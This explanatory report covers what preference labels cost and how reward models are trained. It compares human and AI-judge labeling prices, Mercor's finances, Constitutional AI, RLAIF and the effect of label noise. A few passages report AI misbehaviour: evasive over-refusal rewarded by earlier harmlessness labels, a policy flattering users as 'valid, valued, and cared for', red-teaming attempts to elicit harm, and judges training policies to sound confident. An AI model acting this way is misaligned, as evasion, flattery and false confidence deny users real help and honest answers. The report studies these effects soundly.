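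*Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) reuses the $0.67 figure unchanged to show that its own method costs less than a sixth as much as human labeling. The price affects the dollar amounts but hardly changes the ratio, because nearly all the saving comes from buying labels for only 15% of the examples. A reader who sees $0.67 in two papers might mistake it for two separate findings.

In *HRLAIF*, ¥6.3 pays for three annotators to label each pair, so a single label costs ¥2.1, or about $0.30. With one annotator per pair, a developer could have labeled three times as many pairs for the same money, but with less protection against mistakes.

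Human labels can be cheaper still when the task is simpler than a comparison. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that 5,000 labels on short TikTok comments, collected to train a hate-speech classifier, cost $416, or about eight cents each. At the study's pay rate of £9 an hour, eight cents buys about 25 seconds of work. Someone comparing two answers of several paragraphs can't read them in that time, so classification prices are a poor guide to the cost of a preference dataset.

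### Where the $1.30 comes from

The highest published price, $1.30, has the loosest connection to comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from a 2022 Anthropic paper by Ganguli and others on red teaming, in which crowdworkers tried to talk a model into harmful behaviour. The paper reports that the crowdworkers cost at least $60,000. That is about $1.54 for each of the roughly 39,000 dialogues it describes, or about $1.33 for each of the roughly 45,000 samples in the public release. Banerjee and colleagues chose $1.30 as a cautious figure near the bottom of this range.

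The $60,000 paid for dialogues, however, and inventing an attack and pursuing it over several messages takes more effort than choosing between two answers. One conversation can also contain several choices. At about four per conversation, as in Anthropic's ordinary chats, each comparison would have cost only about a third of a dollar. The full cost would be higher, because $60,000 is a minimum for the workers' pay alone.

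So the true price of a comparable preference label could be several times lower or higher. The paper checks how much its results change at prices from $1.00 to $1.60, but that range is narrow for such an uncertain number.

Banerjee and colleagues also apply one price, $1.30, to very different datasets. One consists of preferences inferred from Reddit scores, without paid annotators. Another, Nvidia's HelpSteer3, has several raters and written reasons for each pair. If three people spent ten minutes each on a pair at $25 an hour, their wages alone would come to $12.50. Banerjee and colleagues do say that $1.30 is a replication cost, meaning what someone might pay to commission data of this general type, not what each dataset originally cost. It is a reasonable order of magnitude for quick judgments by crowdworkers, but probably far too low for a dataset like HelpSteer3.

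### What experts earn in 2026

Most published prices are for generalists, but much of the recent demand is for specialists. Bloomberg reported in October 2026 that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys, $170 for experts in condensed matter physics and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

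Headline rates like these are at the top of a very wide range. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the commercial job board AITraining.jobs, covers 3,988 open roles that stated an hourly rate on December 4, 2026. For each field, it compares the median rates that different platforms advertised.

| Field | Highest platform median | Lowest platform median |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
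| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Some of this gap reflects where the platforms hire, but even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work. For law, medicine and finance combined, median pay ranged from $24 at Volga Partners to $300 at Surge AI. With everything else in the expert budget unchanged, 50,000 pairs would cost about $900,000 at the lower rate and about $11 million at the higher one.

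The $100 in the expert budget is close to the median advertised rate of $90 for mathematics and science roles open to US residents. Actual earnings may differ from advertised rates, and two platforms may use the same job title for different levels of skill. For example, a physician with years of practice and a nursing student may both count as medical experts. The roles also aren't limited to comparing answers.

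### How much the industry spends, and on what

Mercor's leaked accounts give the clearest view of the market. The company began in 2023 as a recruiting platform and now supplies specialists to AI laboratories. Citing financial documents, The Information reported in July 2026 that Mercor had gross revenue of $614 million in the first half of the year, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT.

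*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026), an account of this report on the Chinese technology site Zhidx, wrongly describes the 70% as growth over the same period a year earlier, which would be a much slower rise. It also relays further details from the documents. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, which would be some $410 million in those six months. Its gross margin was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026, the latter being the figure used in the worked budgets. The company expects a margin of 46% next year and 56% in 2030. If the margin reached 56% and wages stayed the same, customers would pay about 50% more for each hour of an expert's time than they did in mid-2026.

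A separate report fits these numbers. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), an article by Lora Kelley of The New York Times that ran in The Star in August, says Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, which would come to about $1.5 billion a year. In June, according to 茄子, Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year, and two-thirds of that is about $1.3 billion.

The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor reached $3 billion in annualized gross revenue at the end of October 2026. That figure projects the latest pace of sales over twelve months, so it isn't what Mercor earned in 2026. It also includes everything customers spend, even the part that goes straight to contractors.

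This spending covers much more than comparisons. When Mercor announced in November that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, its chief executive described a business built on evaluations, post-training and practice environments for AI agents. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) mentions the purchase of Deeptune, which recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in. Evaluations, which measure what a model can do, and environments, which give it tasks to attempt, are not preference datasets.

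Contractors describe the same mixture. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", follows a former journalist it calls Katya. On her first Mercor project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, then an ideal answer to each, and then a rubric, a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. A judge can use the rubric to score other answers. Each task took hours. On her second project, she graded real chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the model followed instructions. This was closer to preference labeling, but she scored the conversations against criteria instead of choosing between two answers.

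A rubric costs much more than a comparison. The job advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. At $45, a three-hour task costs $135 in wages, about as much as a hundred three-minute comparisons at $25 an hour. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have spent billions of dollars getting professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like. None of the revenue figures separates this spending from spending on comparisons, so they can't be used to work out what the industry spends on preference data.

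### Human data and the cost of computing

The best-known comparison of labeling and computing costs has the same difficulty. *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, compares total 2024 revenue estimates for large labeling companies, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total reported computing costs of training leading models from that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. The labeling revenue was about 3.1 times the computing costs.

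The two totals cover different activities. The revenue total includes everything the companies sold, while the computing total includes only each model's final training run. Zhu and Kang say in footnotes that they left out the research before those runs and the cost of building data centers. A laboratory runs many experiments and discards many partly trained models before the final run, and it often buys human data for those experiments too.

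Scale AI's customers don't match the listed models either. *Scale AI's Sales Nearly Quadrupled in First Half* (Weinberg) names Google as a Scale AI customer, but Google's Gemini is not among the models that Zhu and Kang list. If they left Gemini out of the training total, the ratio counts Google's spending on labels but not its spending on training.

Both mismatches raise the ratio. It would fall below 1 if the developers' full computing bill was more than 3.1 times the cost of their final runs, or if less than about a third of the labeling revenue went into the models on the list. If half the revenue went into those models and the full computing bill was 1.6 times the cost of the final runs, the two sides would be about equal. The revenue total also leaves out smaller vendors and annotators whom the laboratories employ themselves, which lowers the ratio. The estimate is good evidence that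 human data had become a major expense by 2024, but it doesn't establish that human data cost more than computing.

Zhu and Kang's figure for growth is weaker. They report that labeling costs grew 88-fold between 2023 and 2024, and they acknowledge that Mercor's rise from a tiny base accounts for most of this. But total spending cannot have grown that fast. Weinberg reports that Scale AI's sales nearly quadrupled to almost $400 million in a half-year, apparently the first half of 2024, so they were around $100 million in the same period a year earlier. Multiplying that $100 million alone by 88 gives almost $9 billion, about ten times Scale AI's $870 million in revenue for all of 2024. An average of the companies' separate growth rates could perhaps reach 88-fold, but it would be a poor measure of growth in the market as a whole.

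Zhu and Kang also compare the costs of labels and computing for two individual models, assuming a price of about $100 per label. The Chinese company MiniMax used about $500,000 of computing to train its M1 reasoning model with reinforcement learning on about 140,000 samples. Human labels for those samples would have cost $14 million at $100 each, 28 times as much as the computing. Zhu and Kang point out that the labels would cost more than the computing even at a tenth of that price. At the general budget's $2.80 each, however, they would cost about $390,000, which is less than the computing. The other model, SkyRL-SQL, writes database queries and needed only $360 of computing, so 600 labels would cost more than the training even at $2.80 each.

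Zhu and Kang priced expert-written problems and solutions, not preferences, because both models learned from problems with checkable answers. If comparisons had made up a fifth of labeling revenue in 2024, a share chosen only for illustration, they would have cost about 60% as much as the final training runs. Including the missing research computing would lower that percentage.

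## Collecting AI comparisons, and what they still cost

An AI judge can compare two answers for a small fraction of a cent, which almost eliminates the wages that make up most of the cost of human data. The developer still needs prompts, answers, instructions and a way to check the quality of the labels, and this checking can cost more than producing them.

### The labeling procedure

As with human annotators, the first step is to write instructions, which here go in a prompt. The prompt in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* had up to four parts: a description of the task, optional solved examples, the text with two candidate answers, and a closing line such as "Preferred Response=", after which the judge had to write 1 or 2. The description could be one sentence asking which summary was better, or a page of definitions like the ones human annotators receive.

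The developer then samples two answers to each prompt, often by running one model twice with different random seeds, and sends both to the judge. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, so the developer can record the judge's probabilities as well as the winner. Suppose the judge gives the token 1 a probability of 0.6 and the token 2 a probability of 0.2, with the rest spread over other tokens. Rescaled to add up to 1, those become 0.75 and 0.25. These two numbers are a soft label, which trains the reward model to treat the first answer as probably better, whereas a hard label would record only that the first answer won.

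Judges also tend to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. To cancel this position bias, Lee and colleagues showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the probabilities. If a judge gave 0.7 to whichever answer came first, each answer would average 0.5 and position would not decide the label. Their largest judge picked the same position in both orders for 18% of pairs, usually the first. The smallest did so for 56% of pairs, nearly always picking the second. The three newer judges in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) still leaned toward the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60% of the time.

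A stricter rule is to accept a verdict only if both orders give the same winner. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) does this to choose among candidate solutions and picks at random when the orders disagree. For a training set, dropping such a pair makes more sense than recording a random winner.

Some developers ask the judge many times and take the majority. Banerjee and colleagues collected 32 votes per pair in random order and dropped the 754 helpfulness pairs that ended in a tie. But repetition doesn't always help. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 sampled explanations per pair, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was. The randomness probably caused the drop, since the single explanation had used none, but going from 4 samples to 16 made almost no difference.

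The last step is to compare a sample of the labels with human ones. Lee and colleagues used 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled pairs per task to choose their prompts. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before choosing usually raised agreement with the human labels slightly. Adding solved examples to the prompt helped only on harmlessness, and adding eight reduced agreement on summaries to 69.8%. The best prompt beat the simplest one by less than three percentage points on every task.

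Even a small gain in agreement with people may matter. Lee and colleagues trained one summarisation policy on labels that agreed with people 76.1% of the time and another on labels that agreed 78.0% of the time. People preferred the second policy's summaries in 59% of comparisons, even though its reward model was less accurate at predicting human choices (74.2% compared with 77.9%). So agreement with people is a useful check on a judge, but it doesn't reliably predict how well the trained policy will perform.

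### Constitutional AI

The method began at Anthropic with *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), an attempt to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. The researchers wrote 16 short principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

Training started with a supervised stage. An already helpful assistant answered prompts designed to provoke harm, criticised each answer in light of a principle, and then revised the answer. If asked how to get into a neighbour's wifi, it might first recommend an app, then revise its answer to explain that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions.

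The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each provoking prompt, and a judge compared them under a randomly chosen principle. Under one principle, the judge picked the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. But when the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and policies trained on them gave more extreme answers, so the researchers limited every probability to between 40% and 60%.

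People still supplied a large part of the data.

| Part | From people | From models |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | 16 | none |
| Provoking prompts | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Helpfulness comparisons | 135,296 | none |
| Harmlessness comparisons | none | 182,831 |

About 43% of the comparisons used to train the reward model therefore came from people. At $2.80 per pair, the rate in the previous section's general budget, those comparisons alone would cost about $380,000. The helpful assistant that wrote the first answers had also been trained on human comparisons.

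Crowdworkers found the resulting models less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than models trained on human labels for both qualities. But the human harmlessness labels came from Anthropic's earlier project and probably rewarded evasive replies, while the crowdworkers who judged the finished models had instructions to prefer replies that engaged with the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a model labels harmfulness better than people who have the same instructions. AI labels were also faster to revise. When the models became too accusatory, the researchers could rewrite the principles and label everything again without hiring anyone.

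Too much training on the judge's preferences also led the policy to tell users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for" in most of its responses to provoking prompts.

### AI and human labels on the same pairs

Lee and colleagues at Google made a more controlled comparison in 2023. They took existing human datasets for three tasks (summarising Reddit posts, writing helpful replies and writing harmless ones) and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, relabel the same pairs. They then trained reward models and policies on each set of labels, starting from the much smaller PaLM 2 Extra-Small. Human evaluators compared the resulting policies with each other and with the SFT model.

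| Result | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 71% | 73% |
| The same, corrected for length | 59% | 61% |
| Helpful replies preferred to the SFT model's | 63% | 64% |
| The same, corrected for length | 61% | 61% |
| Replies rated harmless (SFT model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The small differences on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, and in direct comparisons evaluators liked the two policies about equally. The advantage of AI labels on harmlessness was significant. Training the reward model on both kinds of labels did not improve on using human labels alone.

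This is good evidence that an AI judge could replace the labelers on these tasks, but the research still relied on people. The prompts and answer pairs came from datasets that people had built, and the researchers had chosen the judge's instructions by checking them against human labels.

The paper's appendix estimates what the AI labels would cost. The judge read about 830 tokens and wrote about 61 for each verdict, and it needed two verdicts per pair to cover both orders. At GPT-4's 2023 prices of $0.03 per thousand tokens read and $0.06 per thousand written, that gives

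2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06 per pair,

less than a tenth of the paper's $0.67 for a human label. The labels actually came from PaLM 2, not GPT-4, and the estimate leaves out the work of setting up the judge.

PaLM 2 Large was much bigger than the policy, so its labels may simply have passed on the larger model's abilities. To test this, Lee and colleagues repeated the summarisation experiment with an Extra-Small judge. It agreed with people on only 62.7% of pairs, but evaluators still preferred the resulting policy to the SFT model 68% of the time, or 59% after correcting for length. A weak judge can be useful because its random mistakes partly cancel out over tens of thousands of pairs.

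### Scoring answers during training

Lee and colleagues also tried training without a preference dataset or reward model. In direct RLAIF, the judge scores each of the policy's answers from 1 to 10 during training. The software averages the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If the judge puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score is 7.5. This average can capture smaller differences between answers than a single whole number could. The software then rescales it to a reward between −1 and 1.

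On summaries, evaluators preferred the direct policy to the SFT model 74% of the time. They preferred it to the policy trained through a reward model, with a judge of the same size, 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. Lee and colleagues suggest that the reward model loses some of the judge's information and becomes outdated as the policy changes, and that using the judge to read each new answer avoids both problems.

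For helpful replies, the judge and the starting policy were exactly the same model, and the trained policy beat that model 66% of the time. The model could apparently recognise better replies than it usually wrote.

The direct method needs a feedback source but no preference dataset. A developer pays once for a dataset's labels and can reuse them in later training runs. With the direct method, the developer pays throughout training, because the judge model has to evaluate every answer. Lee and colleagues used their smallest model as the judge to save computing.

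### Practice in 2025 and 2026

These experiments used models much weaker than today's. According to Lambert, language models became dependable judges only with GPT-4 and its successors. The early method took the judge's preference from the probabilities of two tokens, but judges now commonly write out their reasoning before choosing. They may also score answers against rubrics instead of comparing them.

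Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs from $1 to more than $10, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. He recommends trying AI feedback first, but expects large projects to add human data eventually. Leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, although academic studies often find that AI labels perform about as well. Nvidia has trained models on a mixture of human and AI labels. Some researchers send the difficult comparisons to people and the rest to an AI judge.

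His rule of thumb is that human labels have high noise and low bias, and AI labels the reverse. Human labels are low in bias only by comparison, since annotators share a liking for long or flattering answers. But some of their mistakes differ from person to person, while a single AI judge can repeat the same mistake across a whole dataset.

### An itemised bill

Banerjee and colleagues published a full account of what they spent on synthetic comparisons. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote the conversations and two candidate answers for each, and Qwen-3-32B, a model with public weights, judged the answers to label each pair. The costs below are for about 105,000 helpfulness pairs at July 2026 prices.

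| Item | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, text read | 273 million | $0.05 | $13.67 |
| Generation, text written | 24 million | $0.08 | $1.89 |
| Judging, text read | 958 million | $0.29 | $277.74 |
| Judging, text written | 1,313 million | $0.59 | $774.92 |
| Total | | | about $1,068 |

The 105,128 usable pairs cost $1,068, or about 1.02 cents each. Judging accounted for about $1,053, nearly 99% of the total. The judge voted 32 times on each of 105,882 pairs, for about 3.4 million votes at $0.0003 each. It processed about 280 input tokens and generated about 390 output tokens per vote, and the output tokens made up almost three-quarters of the total cost.

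Generating conversations was so cheap that the team could discard about half of the 214,528 it produced, mostly before they reached the judge. It removed answers of unusual length and near-copies of a few stock conversations.

Longer texts cost more. The summarisation pairs came to 1.9 cents each, because the judge had to read whole posts and also wrote more.

### What fewer votes would save and risk

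The cost of judging rises in proportion to the number of votes.

| Votes per pair | Judging | Total | Price per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 | $48 | 0.05 cents |
| 2 | $66 | $81 | 0.08 cents |
| 8 | $263 | $279 | 0.27 cents |
| 32 | $1,053 | $1,068 | 1.02 cents |

Using one vote per pair would have saved about $1,020. On average, 91.9% of the votes on a pair matched its majority, so a single vote would have changed the label on about 8% of pairs, or roughly 8,500. Many of those would be close calls. If the majority was right on half of those 8,500 pairs, accuracy would not change, but if it was right on 75% of them, a single vote would make the whole dataset about four percentage points less accurate.

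Two votes per pair, one in each order, look like a good compromise. The same consistency figure implies that the two votes would disagree on between 8% and 16% of pairs, which the developer could drop and replace for a few dollars.

The number of votes per pair hardly matters when the judge is cheap. But Lee and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 cost nearly three cents per verdict, and at that price 32 votes on every pair would have cost about $97,000.

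### Costs that the bill leaves out

The $1,068 covers only tokens, not the work of writing the prompts, building the filters and checking whether the judge was reliable.

Banerjee and colleagues checked a different judge, the one that evaluated their finished models, against two of the authors, who each labeled 50 helpfulness comparisons. The judge agreed with one author on 72% of them and with the other on 76%, and the two authors agreed with each other on 80%. With only 50 comparisons, the 76% figure has a margin of error of about 12 points. The paper reports how consistent the judge that labeled the training data was with itself, but not how often it agreed with humans.

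Narrowing the margin to three points would take about 780 human-labeled comparisons. At $2.80 each, they would cost about $2,200, twice as much as all the AI labels. At the expert price of $75, they would cost more than $58,000. That is still a small part of what a full human dataset would cost, and the same sample can test several judges. But a developer in a specialist field should expect to pay more than one cent per pair once these human labels are included.

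Providers' terms can also limit who may use the labels. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement prohibits business customers from using its models' output to develop AI models that compete with its products. One exception covers models mainly intended to classify or organise data, if the customer doesn't distribute them. A private reward model might qualify, but the agreement doesn't mention reward models, and the policy trained on its scores would be a text generator. A second exception covers customising OpenAI's own models through its services. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which apply to consumers, prohibit both developing competing models and extracting output automatically.

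A hospital that trains an internal tool is in a different position from a company that builds a rival chatbot, but both would need to check their provider's current terms. Using a judge with public weights can avoid the problem if its licence allows this use. Banerjee and colleagues used only models with public weights, and their judge had the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

### Biases that more votes cannot remove

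Repeated votes reduce random variation in a judge's answers, but not its consistent preferences. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measured how many verdicts it takes to identify which of two AI systems people prefer. For 23 pairs of systems with a clear enough human preference, 100 human votes or fewer were always sufficient. Two inexpensive judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs. No number of verdicts tested was enough for Claude Opus 5.5 to match the human preference on 8 pairs, or for GPT-6 Luna to match it on 16. The study ranks whole systems instead of labeling training pairs, but the same limit applies to a judge that labels a dataset.

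A stronger or more expensive model is therefore not necessarily a better stand-in for people, though it may have fewer other faults. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested fifteen judges and found a strong preference for long answers in the cheap ones and none in the most capable. It recommends testing each judge on each task with a few trusted labels.

The choice of judge can change many of the labels in a dataset. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs, and on 23% of the pairs at least a third of the definite verdicts went against the majority. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that an agreement rate can hide these differences. Two judges might each agree with people 75% of the time, with one disagreeing mostly on long answers and the other on answers with many citations.

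Combining several judges helps only where their mistakes differ. The three judges in *Automated Concept Discovery* agreed with each other about 80% of the time but with people only about 70%, which suggests that the judges shared some preferences that people did not. *Judging the Judges* (2026) warns that a policy trained on judges' scores inherits the biases those judges share. It adds that discarding cases where judges disagree may remove those where only one judge noticed a safety problem.

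### Why the judge has to know the subject

A label can teach the policy to give better answers only if the judge had a basis for choosing the better one. In the rent example from the first section, suppose both answers state how much notice the landlord must give, but one gets the period wrong. If the judge lacks information about the local law and picks at random, its labels contain no information about the law. If it consistently picks the answer that sounds more certain, a larger dataset will more strongly train the policy to sound confident.

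Recognising the better answer is often easier than writing it, as the experiment with identical models showed, so the judge doesn't need to be able to write it. A reference answer or a search engine can supply missing facts, but the judge still needs some way to tell the answers apart. Before relying on AI labels, Bai and colleagues tested models on 438 comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and found that the larger ones were approaching the performance of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. Lee and colleagues advise that carefully trained human experts should remain the standard in medicine, law and employment.

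Lambert thinks most teams no longer need to train their own judge unless the task depends on information that isn't on the public internet. Unusual tastes may be another exception. *LLMAdBench* (2026) asked people which of two chatbot answers containing advertisements they preferred, with ties allowed. A majority vote of eight general-purpose judges matched the human verdict only 48% of the time when the advertisements were labeled and 50% when they weren't. A small 8-billion-parameter judge did significantly better in both cases, but only after its developers trained it on human preferences.

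## Training a reward function on the comparisons

A reward model learns from the recorded choices to score each new answer the policy writes. The quality of its scores depends on the number of comparisons, how many labels are wrong, and how strongly later training exploits the model's mistakes.

### From choices to scores

The standard method uses a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden strength, and that answer A beats answer B with a probability equal to A's share of their combined strength. Strengths must be positive, so Lambert writes each one as e^r, where the score r can be any number. The probability then becomes

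P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores are each preferred half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% chance.

Training looks for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, it tries to reduce

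loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to zero when the chosen answer is far ahead, and it grows steadily when the reward model has the pair the wrong way round.

Suppose a reward model gives the fuller answer to the landlord question a score of 1.2 and the vaguer one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that an annotator chooses the fuller answer is σ(0.8) ≈ 0.69. If the annotator chose it, the loss is −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37. If the annotator chose the vaguer answer, which had a predicted probability of 0.31, the loss is −log 0.31 ≈ 1.17.

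How strongly the pair affects training depends on the size of the gradient on the score difference, which equals the probability the model gave to the response the annotator rejected. That is 0.31 in the first case, where training widens the gap between the scores, and 0.69 in the second, where training narrows it. For a pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points, it is only 0.05, so most of the learning comes from pairs that the model scores closely or gets wrong, which often include mislabeled ones.

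### Giving a language model a single output

A language model normally ends in a layer that produces a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a scalar head, a small layer with one output. The rest of the network turns the prompt and the answer into a list of numbers at the last token (4,096 in the open model Mistral 7B). The head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score.

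Liu, Shi and Sun point out that training only the head's weights would be ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. Developers usually train the whole network, but it starts from a language model that can already process the text, so thousands of comparisons can be enough, even though pretraining needed trillions of words.

For each pair, the model scores the chosen and rejected answers with the same weights, and the software adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Most developers go through the data only once to avoid overfitting, but in *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained many reward models under controlled conditions, and eight of their best 18 had gone through the data twice.

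However, repeating the same data is a poor substitute for collecting more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found no improvement in final results from going through a dataset four times instead of once, while one pass through four times as many comparisons worked substantially better.

### Why only score differences mean anything

If the two rent answers scored 11.2 and 10.4 instead of 1.2 and 0.4, the predicted probability and the loss would be the same, so the comparisons can't determine the overall level of the scores. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the level could also shift by a different amount for each prompt without changing the loss. A rent answer that scores 1.2 is therefore not necessarily better than a poem that scores 0.9.

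Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change which policy is best in reinforcement learning, because it raises every policy's average reward equally. Multiplying the scores does matter. Doubling them would raise the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.83 and make the KL penalty half as strong relative to the reward.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that all answers to a prompt lie on one scale, so it can't represent preferences in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Lambert notes that people can have such preferences when the choices are complex. The model also can't distinguish a small difference in quality from a difference in taste. If 69% of annotators want the detailed rent answer and 31% firmly prefer a brief one, the model learns a gap of 0.8, the same as if everybody slightly favoured the detailed answer. Reinforcement learning then pushes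 the policy towards detail for all users.

### What wrong labels cost

Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on about 63% of comparisons, as the section on collecting them described. A simple model converts that figure into an error rate. Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that each annotator finds it with the same probability p, and that annotators make mistakes independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

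p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

The solution is p ≈ 0.755, so each annotator is right about 75% of the time. The error rate, ε, is about 0.245.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked out how such errors affect training. They proved that the shortfall of the trained policy, compared with the best possible one, is at most proportional to

[1 / (1 − 2ε)] · √(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of comparisons. To keep this limit the same when labels are noisy, n has to grow by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2ε)². With ε at 0.245, the factor is 3.8, so a developer needs about four times as many labels as with perfect annotators.

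The square arises because wrong labels cancel right ones. Out of 100 labels, about 75 are right and 25 are wrong, which leaves a net signal of about 50. The random variation hasn't shrunk, so the signal is half as strong relative to it. Random variation in an average falls with the square root of the number of labels, so halving the variation takes four times as many labels.

Under these assumptions (1 − 2ε)² equals twice the agreement rate minus one, which makes the conversion easy.

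| Agreement between two annotators | Each one is right | Labels needed for each perfect label |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 75% | 3.8 |
| 72.6% | 84% | 2.2 |
| 77.3% | 87% | 1.8 |
| 90% | 95% | 1.25 |

At 63% agreement, a dataset of 50,000 comparisons is worth about 13,000 perfect ones.

By the same arithmetic, when prompts and answers are cheap, it is better to label more pairs once than fewer pairs three times. If three annotators with 63% agreement label each pair and the majority decides, the label is right 85% of the time, and the developer needs only about twice as many pairs as with perfect labels. But each pair takes three labels, so the total is about 6.1 labels for each perfect one, compared with 3.8 for single labels on new pairs. Repeated labels are still useful for finding careless annotators and building a reliable test set.

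The factor of four is a rough guide. The proof covers a simplified class of policies, requires that the starting model's answers cover the relevant possibilities well, and gives an upper limit on the shortfall rather than a prediction. It also assumes that every pair has the same known chance of being mislabeled. Real annotators make more mistakes on near-ties, where a wrong label does less damage, so the true factor may be lower. Shared biases have the opposite effect because they raise agreement, which makes the formula overestimate the labels' accuracy.

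Chowdhury and colleagues show how to correct the loss when the errors are random and the developer knows their rate. The correction subtracts a fraction of the loss that the pair would have had with its label reversed. The corrected loss is the same on average as the loss with clean labels, but it varies more from pair to pair, so a developer with noisy labels still has to pay for more comparisons.

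### How many pairs are enough

Published datasets range from the 900 comparisons used to train a simulated backflip to the 26 million curated pairs that Liu and colleagues at Skywork used. The right number depends on how varied the task is and how well the starting model has already learned it.

Reward models can learn almost nothing from very small datasets. Gao and colleagues found that reward models built from GPT-3 hardly improved on chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, whatever the model's size. Beyond that point, all of them improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. The threshold may be specific to their setup, since they mention that other results inside OpenAI contradicted part of this finding.

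Above the minimum, accuracy rises slowly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an approximate formula for reward models that Anthropic trained on its helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 · log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 · log(D / 80,000)

P is the number of parameters in the reward model and D is the number of comparisons. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 80,000 comparisons therefore gets 72% of new pairs right. The base of the logarithm isn't given in the formula. Ten times as many comparisons would add about 3.5 percentage points if the logarithm is natural, or 1.5 points if it is to base 10. With either base, increasing the dataset by some factor helps about twice as much as increasing the model by the same factor. Collecting ten times as many comparisons means 720,000 more, which would cost about $2 million at $2.80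 per pair.

The formula doesn't apply to OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, where Anthropic saw a sharp change somewhere between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters, and no simple formula fitted.

More data also helps with some qualities more than others. *WorldPM* (2025) describes reward models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, trained on about 15 million preferences from public forums. The models steadily improved at spotting deceptive answers as data and model size grew. Only the larger models improved on questions with definite answers, and results on subjective preferences showed no trend. One likely reason is that the subjective tests reflected the tastes of a limited number of people or AI judges, which models can't learn from millions of votes by other people.

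Training on the forum data first still improved models that were then trained on human preference datasets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples, with gains of more than 5% on many of the important tests. A team with a small budget could therefore start from such a reward model and buy comparisons only for what is specific to its task.

### Testing a reward model

The cheapest test of a reward model is held-out accuracy. Developers set aside some of the comparisons, often a tenth, and count how often the model scores the chosen answer higher. They should split the data by prompt, because the test is too easy when training and held-out pairs share a prompt or an answer.

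Noisy labels limit a reward model's measured accuracy. If annotators are right 75.5% of the time, even a perfect reward model will match only 75.5% of their labels. A measured accuracy of 72% would mean that the reward model picks the better answer about 93% of the time, assuming that its mistakes are independent of the annotators'. This is one reason accuracies in the low seventies have been good enough to train useful assistants. Label noise also means that a developer can't compare two reward models by their accuracy on different datasets.

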